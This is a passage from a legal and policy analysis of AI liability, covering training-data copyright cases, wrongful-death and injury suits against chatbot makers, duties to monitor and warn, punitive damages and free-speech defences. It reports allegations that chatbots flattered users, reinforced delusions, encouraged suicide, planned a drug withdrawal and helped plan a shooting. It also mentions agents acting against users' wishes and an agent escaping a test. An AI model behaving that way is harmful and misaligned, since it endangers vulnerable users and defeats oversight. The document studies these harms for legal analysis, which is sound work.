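Stein's decision, and the appeals that follow, could go in three main directions. A broad win for developers would make training fair use wherever the copies came from. Under a split decision like *Bartz*, training would be fair use, but using pirated sources or producing copied output would not. A win for publishers would require developers to get permission for most copyrighted training data.

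| | Broad win for developers | Split decision | Win for publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | For paywalled archives and live news | Also one lawful copy of each book | For most of the training data |
| Data records | Little legal reason to keep them | Proof of where each copy came from | Proof of permission for each work |
| Memorisation filters | Still useful against copied output | Strong reason to use them | Strong reason, and less unlicensed text to leak |
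| Secrecy | Less to hide | Strong reason to hide old sources | Strongest reason to hide past training |
| Market entry | Easiest | Cost of buying and scanning a library | Hard without collective licences |

Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* predicted, before the *Ross* ruling, that a win for Thomson Reuters would speed up licensing. That is probably right, but some licensing would continue even if developers won. OpenAI signed deals with the Associated Press in 2023 and News Corp in 2024, before any court had ruled on chatbots. Licences also give developers things that fair use does not, such as reliable access to new articles and the end of a lawsuit.

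A memorisation filter compares a model's answer with protected text and blocks long matches. Developers can also reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, because models tend to memorise passages that appear many times. The risk of memorisation varies greatly between books. Llama could produce only 50 words from the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books, but Cooper and colleagues estimated in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that a larger Llama model had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. They counted a passage as memorised if the model would reproduce 50 tokens of it, or roughly 35 to 40 words, at least half the time.

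Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filter. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a developer that publishes its weights would also be distributing copies of every work the model has memorised. Companies that release open models would then have to prevent memorisation during training, while competitors that keep their weights private could still rely on filters.

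Outsiders cannot easily tell how often a model copies. OpenAI said in 2024 that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples of copying. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in Disney's suit against Midjourney, in which a California judge held that the studio did not have to reveal the prompts it had left out of its complaint. Midjourney has a serious problem if 40 infringing pictures came from 50 prompts, but a modest filter might solve it if they came from 50,000. The ruling protects lawyers' preparation for a case, but it also keeps the public from learning how many prompts Disney used.

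Licence costs would fall hardest on new companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Ten such deals would cost $500 million a year, which is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and more than the entire revenue of most start-ups. Exclusive deals would be worse, because new companies could not license the same work at all. Congress dealt with a similar danger in the music business in 1909 by creating a compulsory licence. A compulsory licence for AI training, with a fee set as a percentage of revenue like the one for cable systems, would let small developers start cheaply. It would also take away copyright owners' right to refuse, so many authors and publishers would oppose it.

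In the *Ross* appeal, newer legal research companies filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) in support of Ross. They had an interest in the result, since an established company can keep competitors out by refusing to license its data to them. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, so a market for licences would not necessarily have allowed Ross to compete.

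Copyright law applies country by country, which is why Getty dropped its training claim in London. A strict American rule might therefore lead developers to move some training to countries with broader copyright exceptions, such as Japan and Singapore. They would still have to sell the models in the United States, where copyright owners could sue over the output.

### How much of this bears on safety

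Copyright damages make a developer pay for authors' losses, but they do not change what it would owe if its model helped someone build a weapon or encouraged a user to commit suicide. The developer's incentive to prevent those harms therefore stays about the same. Licensing training data, such as the *New York Times* archive, does not make a model less dangerous either. Large settlements use up money, some of which might otherwise have gone to safety research, but there is no reason to think that safety teams would lose more than other teams.

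Good records of training data could make AI models safer, because a developer that knows what is in its data can remove dangerous material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that a model trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject. Records also help developers find private information and check whether the answers to a safety test were in a model's training data. But a split decision would only require proof of purchase, which doesn't show what the data contains. The safety benefit would therefore depend on whether companies also build a searchable index of their data.

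Lawsuits can also make developers more secretive about their training data. Meta's paper on the first Llama model, published in February 2023, listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* used this against the company. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published that July, described its data only in general terms. The lawsuits may not be the main cause, because OpenAI had already withheld such details about GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety, before any author had sued it. Fear of copyright claims still gives every developer a reason to withhold these details, and outside researchers cannot examine undisclosed data.

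Discovery, by contrast, may lead developers to write down less, just as the social media suits gave companies a reason to avoid studying their own products. In the OpenAI case, the plaintiffs obtained millions of anonymised ChatGPT conversations and have fought to learn why the company deleted two collections of books. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which gives outsiders some information without a lawsuit. This requirement seems a better way to get useful records than copyright damages, because a company cannot avoid it by staying quiet.

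The cases may affect safety most by influencing which companies survive. Ross closed because of the cost of its lawsuit, five years before the appeal court ruled. Anthropic, by contrast, paid $1.5 billion, about a ninth of the $13 billion it had raised that month. A rule that only rich companies can afford to follow would leave fewer developers. That could make the industry easier to regulate, and companies with large assets have more to lose if their products injure people, but it would also concentrate power over AI.

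Non-profit developers that publish their full training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI, would be especially exposed to lawsuits, because copyright owners can see every work they used. Safety researchers rely on these developers' models to study how training data affects behaviour. A narrow exemption for non-commercial research would protect this work, and publishers would lose little if nobody could turn the exempt models into commercial products.

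## AI products blamed for injury and death

An AI developer's liability when its model hurts somebody depends on injury law, which is mostly state law. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm, most of them about ChatGPT. Another 30 were filed on 2 September 2026.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

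Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to several of them and killed himself in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Her lawyers call the case the first wrongful death suit against an AI company.

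Garcia argued that the app was defective because it let children in without real age checks, and because its characters posed as real people, therapists and lovers. She sued under strict liability, negligence, wrongful death and Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, the kind of claim that drove suppliers away from medical implants.

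In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and did not publish the terms. No jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges may follow it but are not bound by it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

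The Raines and seven other sets of plaintiffs all object that ChatGPT remembered intimate details from one conversation to the next, imitated human empathy, flattered users and agreed with them, and kept conversations going. The Raines add that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week, and that its software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm without stopping the conversation. OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material, and the Raines say the company chose not to use it here, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

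OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that it had tested the model thoroughly.

In February 2026 a judge combined the case with 11 others and paused them all without setting a trial date, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. By August the cases also named Microsoft, and Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In November the families were still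 in court over whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible at all, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes.

### Delusions, medicine and shootings

Later plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for other kinds of harm. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of conversation with it drove them into psychosis, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). The same group represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, who killed himself after what his family describes as three months of philosophical talk about suffering. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a similar claim by a man with bipolar disorder.

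Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Both estates have sued OpenAI, and in April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the mother's suit was not a reason to dismiss the son's, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The mother's claim tests whether a developer has any legal duty to people outside the conversation.

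Two suits concern medical advice. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died after cutting her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero. Her parents say ChatGPT planned the reduction, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says inaccurate advice made him put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

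The remaining cases concern shootings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The largest set of suits follows a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself.

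### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla has already faced a jury over the software in its cars. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and should have prevented its use on roads it was not built for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator.

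In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the award or at least cut the punitive part to three times the compensation, which they say is the limit under Florida law, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). They also argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

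If Tesla's $43 million share is a third of the harm, the whole harm was about $130 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would pay only that third and would skip any precaution that cost more than a third of the harm it prevented. With them, it pays $243 million, nearly twice the harm, which would be about right if half of all such victims won compensation. The proposed cap would lower the total to about $172 million, or 1.3 times the harm.

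Tesla has settled other cases since the verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a case over Genesis Mendoza, whose Model S hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, rather than face a jury. Tesla also stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing in early 2026, but the verdict may have had little to do with it, because the state's vehicle regulator had threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence over the name.

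### Whether a chatbot is a product

If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, plaintiffs can rely on strict liability. AI companies argue that a chatbot instead provides a service made of words. In their best precedent, a 1991 case, two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the same judges accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might be a product too.

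Conway's distinction between design and ideas follows that case. It works for age checks, time limits and memory, which a company can change regardless of what the chatbot writes. It works badly for flattery, which results from training but appears only in the chatbot's words. It is harder still to apply to medical advice, because a wrong dose is an idea even if poor testing let it through. Some judges may prefer Carolyn Kuhl's approach in the social media cases, where she rejected the product label and allowed negligence claims. The European Union has settled whether software is a product through its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

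Suppose age checks cost a chatbot company $30 million a year, mostly in lost users, and prevent $100 million of harm to children. If courts treat the chatbot as a product and half the families recover damages, the checks save the company $50 million in liability, for a net gain of $20 million. If families must prove carelessness and only one in five succeeds, the checks save $20 million in liability, and the company loses $10 million by adding them. Age checks would also miss most of the people in these cases. Of the first eight San Francisco suits, five concern deaths, and three of the dead were adults aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

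### Defects in a system that never answers the same way twice

Every car built to a bad design has the same fault, but a chatbot may handle a desperate message well one day and badly the next. Companies can argue that no design makes every answer safe, so one terrible answer does not prove a defect. Plaintiffs can respond that the defect is the rate of bad answers, which a better design would lower.

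OpenAI's figures show how such a comparison could work. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm chosen to be difficult, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. In 10,000 such conversations, the older model would fail 2,300 times and the newer one 900 times. A court could treat the difference of 1,400 as the harm that a feasible alternative design would have avoided. The remaining 900 failures would be harder to judge, because nobody may yet know how to prevent them.

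California has two tests for whether a product's design is defective. Under the first, plaintiffs must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, they must show that the design contributed to the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second test suits chatbots better, since few people have settled expectations of them.

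Whether a company would be the first to adopt a precaution depends partly on what courts compare its product with. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Suppose it could spend $10 million on a feature that ends a conversation after repeated signs of danger and offers to connect the user to a person. Suppose also that the feature would prevent $40 million of harm and that no rival chatbot has it. If courts compare ChatGPT with what was possible and half the victims recover damages, the feature saves OpenAI $20 million in damages, for a net gain of $10 million. If courts compare ChatGPT only with its rivals, OpenAI loses the $10 million it spends. Judge Learned Hand faced this problem in 1932, when tugboat owners argued that few tugs carried radio receivers. He held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can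 be too slow to adopt a new device.

Ending a conversation might also do harm, because a person in crisis may experience it as another rejection. When Anthropic gave its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in 2025, it instructed them not to do so if the user might be at risk of self-harm. A court that penalised every failure to end a conversation could push companies to end conversations even when continuing would be safer, because ending them would be easier to defend.

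### Whether the chatbot caused the death

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so they have not held others liable for mere carelessness. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental illness behind it. OpenAI's argument about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts similarly disputes that the company caused his death. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from using a related defence, that their AI acted autonomously.

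The usual standard of proof, more likely than not, is difficult to meet with statistics. If 100 of 100,000 vulnerable users would kill themselves in a year without a chatbot, and 125 do so with one, the chatbot caused 25 deaths, but each of the 125 has only a 20 per cent chance of being among them. If statistics were the only evidence, every family would lose. If each death is valued at $10 million, a $40 million precaution that prevented 10 of those deaths would avoid $100 million of harm, but the company would have no financial reason to take it.

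One answer is proportional liability, under which the company pays every family 20 per cent of its loss. It would then owe $250 million without the precaution and $150 million with it, so the precaution would save it $100 million in liability. Courts rarely allow this in cases about a single product. But chatbot plaintiffs have a complete written record of the exposure, which families in older drug and chemical cases lacked. If the transcripts let half of the 25 families prove their cases, the precaution saves about $50 million in liability and is worth taking.

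The transcripts can also help the company. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI counts over 1,800 refusals in Van Rootselaar's chats and over 500 suggestions that she get professional help. The company adds that her use fell by over 90 per cent after she complained about the newer versions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch. The refusal count reveals little about what the chatbot did the other times. But the figures do suggest that safeguards can drive a dangerous user to a competitor. If the harm moves too, the safeguards reduce one company's liability more than they reduce deaths.

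### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Justice Neil Gorsuch said during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI can produce content that goes beyond selecting or digesting what others wrote, and that the law would not protect such content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

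The argument for Section 230 protection is that a model learned its words from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt, so it resembles a search engine more than an author. OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences in *Raine*. Character Technologies did not rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, which suggests that its lawyers thought the argument was weak. The argument is stronger when a chatbot fetches a web page and quotes it, because another person clearly wrote the text.

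Suppose that having a chatbot refuse to plan withdrawal from anti-seizure drugs, and send the user to a doctor, costs the company $2 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm, half of which the company would have to pay for if it were liable. Refusing would save the company a net $8 million a year without Section 230 protection, but lose it $2 million with that protection. Under a middle rule that protected only quotation, repeating web pages word for word would reduce a company's risk of injury suits but increase its risk of copyright suits.

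### When the company's own monitoring flags a user

OpenAI's systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. The company closed the account but did not call the police, and she opened another. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged her a credible threat and recommended telling the police. They also allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators, but OpenAI denies that this team had any role. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia joined the suits in October, saying that the company's leadership rejected the staff's advice, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

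American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. The main exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it has no such duty because it is not anyone's therapist and *Tarasoff* concerned a "readily identifiable" victim. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. That claim does not depend on *Tarasoff*, because it faults the company for what its product did as well as for staying silent.

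The duty a court chooses would strongly affect whether companies monitor users at all. Suppose four users a year would each carry out an attack causing $50 million of harm. Monitoring costs $20 million and identifies three of them. Staff wrongly decide that one of the three is only writing fiction and report the other two to the police, who stop them.

| Rule | Liability without monitoring | Liability with monitoring | Safety incentive to monitor |
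|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to warn | $0 | $0 | −$20 million |
| Liable for any flagged user who attacks | $0 | $50 million | −$70 million |
| Duty to monitor and respond with reasonable care | $100 million | $0 | +$80 million |

The second rule repeats the mistake of the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling by penalising only companies that monitor what their users write. The third rule depends on a jury forgiving an honest misjudgement about the third user, which is unlikely after a school shooting.

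A duty to alert can also harm people. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000 produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged user in 100 is dangerous. Human reviewers can clear most of the innocent users. But if companies fear liability only for staying silent, they will report doubtful cases, and people with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop telling anyone. A legislature could reduce the problem by protecting companies from liability, whether or not they report, when they follow a published procedure in good faith.

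The size of the incentive also depends on where the cases are tried. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked in September to move the Tumbler Ridge suits to British Columbia, where the witnesses are. Canada limits compensation for pain and suffering to less than C$500,000 a person, so losing there would cost OpenAI much less than losing before a California jury.

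### Tests that become evidence

A company's monitoring and disclosures can give plaintiffs evidence against it. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to a warning OpenAI ignored only because it monitored its users, and the Raines use its record of flagged messages against it. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 quote its own admissions about an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

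Suppose a test before release costs $5 million and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. The company expects to pay for half of any harm, so releasing the model untested costs it $15 million in expected liability. Repairing the flaw costs $20 million and removes 80 per cent of the danger.

If the company tests and repairs, it expects to spend $5 million on the test, $6 million on the repair and $3 million on the harm that remains. The total is $14 million, which is $1 million less than the cost of not testing. But the report on the flaw now proves that the company knew about the remaining danger. If juries therefore add punitive damages of twice the compensation, the cost of the remaining harm rises to $9 million and the total to $20 million. The safety incentive to test falls from $1 million to minus $5 million, even though the company did everything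 one would want.

Punitive damages for ignoring a known danger are valuable, so the remedy is to distinguish companies that acted on their findings from those that did not. Congress did something like this for hospitals in 2005, when it made certain reports to patient safety organisations confidential and kept them out of most lawsuits, while leaving the underlying medical records available. A similar rule for AI testing would let plaintiffs prove what a chatbot wrote but not use the company's candid analysis of why it did so. Families would reasonably object that companies could move embarrassing facts into the protected reports.

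Companies cannot count on keeping users' conversations out of the public record. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal Van Rootselaar's chats in full and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. Companies might respond by storing less, but they would then have less to learn from after an accident.

### Safeguards adopted after the suits

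Character Technologies announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI published a plan for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued and launched parental controls the next month. It later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits, it said it had strengthened its safeguards again.

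Given the timing, the suits probably sped up these changes, but companies faced other pressures at the same time. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and the next month California passed a law requiring operators of these chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In April 2025, before anyone had sued it over a death, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT because users complained. Nobody has compared companies that were sued with companies that were not.

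Lawyers sometimes worry that making a product safer will look like an admission that it was defective. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove that the earlier product was defective. California's courts allow it in strict liability cases, on the theory that a mass producer would not risk further accidents just to keep evidence from a jury. That theory seems sound for OpenAI, which has far more future users than past plaintiffs, but it may not hold for a small company already close to bankruptcy.

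### Harms too large to pay for

Liability adds little to a company's incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has (the judgment-proof problem). Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion, its expected payment is only $5 million.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts use punitive damages to hold AI developers responsible for the risk of accidents too large for them to pay for. Courts would add these damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that its developer can pay for, and the accident shows that a much larger one was possible. For example, suppose a weakness in a system creates $95 million of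 expected harm beyond the developer's means, and the same weakness will probably cause ten ordinary accidents of $1 million each. Courts would add $9.5 million, a tenth of the $95 million, to each award.

Without Weil's damages, a $20 million precaution that halves both risks would save the developer $2.5 million on the disaster and $5 million on the accidents, leaving it $12.5 million worse off. With them, the precaution would save another $47.5 million, leaving the developer $35 million better off.

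Weil's proposal conflicts with current law. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Florida's limit of three times the compensation would allow only $3 million per accident in this example. Many states also require proof of malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop, so the proposal probably needs legislation. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

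A deeper problem is that extra damages for small accidents help prevent a large one only if the small and large accidents share a cause. A chatbot's bad advice about epilepsy drugs is little evidence of whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers would work hardest to prevent the accidents that trigger the extra damages, and the most dangerous weakness might not cause a small accident first.

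Compulsory insurance can discourage dangerous practices before an accident, because insurers can charge more for them, and Weil would require more cover for more capable models. Nuclear power is the usual comparison. Since 1957 US law has required reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and has capped their liability at the combined total, now about $16 billion per accident. By contrast, insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Even $16 billion would cover less than 2 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. Compulsory insurance would therefore improve precautions against accidents costing billions of dollars, but for larger losses only rules that apply before release can do much.

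### Harms without a plaintiff

Some harms give no one a viable lawsuit. If chatbots slightly weaken millions of people's ability to reason, no single user can prove a loss large enough to justify suing. If an AI agent escapes from a test and does no damage, no one can sue in federal court, because plaintiffs there must have a concrete injury.

State governments can partly fill this gap, because consumer protection laws let them collect penalties without proving harm to a specific person. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the eight states followed in October. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, but they also cite damage to critical thinking and agents that act against users' wishes. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That claim comes closest to penalising a risk before it causes an injury, and no court has yet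 decided whether it is valid.

### Whether federal law will override the state claims

Federal law can override state claims, as the airbag rule did in the Honda case, but chatbots currently have no federal safety standard for a state verdict to contradict. OpenAI's December motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases rests on the law of duty, according to TechCrunch. In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, rejecting the argument that the suit's consumer protection claims belonged in federal court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

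Congress could change this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and even that ban would have spared laws that apply to everyone, including ordinary injury law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state's negligence law. The White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress would also leave general laws in place, except that states could not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. Such a statute could end the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits but allow *Raine* to continue, because Adam Raine broke no law.

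A general override therefore looks unlikely, but a narrow one for misuse is a real possibility. The narrow override would apply the first row of the monitoring table nationwide, and developers would again lose money by watching for dangerous users unless Congress required them to do it.

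## Speech: whether AI output and AI safety rules are protected or barred

Congress could repeal a law that blocked state injury claims against AI developers, but it could not overturn a ruling that the Constitution bars those claims. The First Amendment forbids the government to restrict freedom of speech. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for someone's words is using government power. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a jury awarded millions of dollars to a dead marine's father after church members picketed near the funeral with hateful signs. An appeals court threw out the award, and the Supreme Court agreed because the signs addressed matters of public concern.

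A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass this test. Some kinds of speech get much less protection, including fraud, defamation, threats and incitement to immediate violence. If a chatbot's answers are fully protected, a family suing over its advice would have to show that the advice falls into one of these categories, or base its claim on something other than the words, such as missing age checks.

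The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies publish information and to punish them for what they have said. AI developers can therefore invoke it against safety laws as well as lawsuits.

### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at the best-known feeds and not considered everything else the laws covered, such as private messages. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. A state may not interfere with those choices just because it wants a better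 balance of opinions.

Kagan's opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, was unsure whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, raised a similar doubt about AI decisions that programmers themselves cannot explain.

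Chatbots fall on both sides of Kagan's line. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents about how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them, which resembles applying a platform's content standards. But developers also train models on users' ratings, which can teach a model to write whatever pleases users. The flattery that the families in the San Francisco cases complain about would therefore have one of the weaker claims to protection.

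If courts extended *Moody* to chatbots, a developer would have a legal reason to write down its standards and train its models to meet them, because those standards would support a speech defence equally well whether they were good or bad.

### What the judge in Garcia declined to decide

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide. It cited cases in which courts rejected claims against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons after young people killed themselves. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She said the company had compared its characters to games and other protected media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She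 also cited Barrett's doubts in *Moody*.

Conway only refused to end the case early. She did not decide that chatbots have no free speech protection, though people sometimes describe the ruling that way. The company could have raised its free speech argument again after discovery, but it settled first.

If the company had won the point, it would have had almost no legal reason to restrain what its characters wrote, though a duty to check ages might have survived. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, using a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. That reasoning may not cover ordinary chatbots, because minors have no right to see the material behind the Texas age checks but can lawfully read most of what a chatbot writes.

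### Who is speaking

Law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what AI models produce. They say it protects the developer's right to speak through the model it designed, as well as users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech with the model's help.

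The developer's right is the least convincing of the three when a model writes something that nobody at the company intended or would defend. When ChatGPT invents a crime, it is odd to call the invention OpenAI's message. The users' rights are stronger. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without suggesting that the foreign governments sending it had First Amendment rights. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a campaign leaflet is plainly exercising a right to speak.

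Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). A model can produce almost any text, its developer does not know what it will write, and the user has not written it either. Salib concludes that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, and that a right to listen requires a speaker. He also worries that if output were protected, a law against models that explain how to make a biological weapon might have to pass strict scrutiny.

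A law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would be a problem for Salib's argument. It would control what hundreds of millions of people read, and it should not be constitutional just because a machine composed the sentences. A court could strike the law down for its motive, but that would give users much of the protection that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson want.

Their position has a difficulty too. They accept that the usual exceptions apply to AI, but most of those exceptions depend on the speaker's state of mind. Incitement, for example, requires intent. In a 1997 case about a manual for contract killers, a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. A chatbot has no intent that courts recognise, and its developer usually knows nothing about the particular conversation.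 If judges apply the exceptions literally, a chatbot that helps plan a murder could be better protected than a person who wrote the same words.

A sensible compromise would treat laws that suppress opinions as restrictions on users' speech, but allow courts to hold developers liable for carelessly designing a model that gives dangerous instructions. Developers would then still have a reason to test for dangerous answers. They would mostly lose that reason if a speech defence ended such suits before discovery.

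### False accusations: Walters v. OpenAI

Defamation law already makes people pay damages for some speech, within First Amendment limits. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A private person must usually prove at least negligence.

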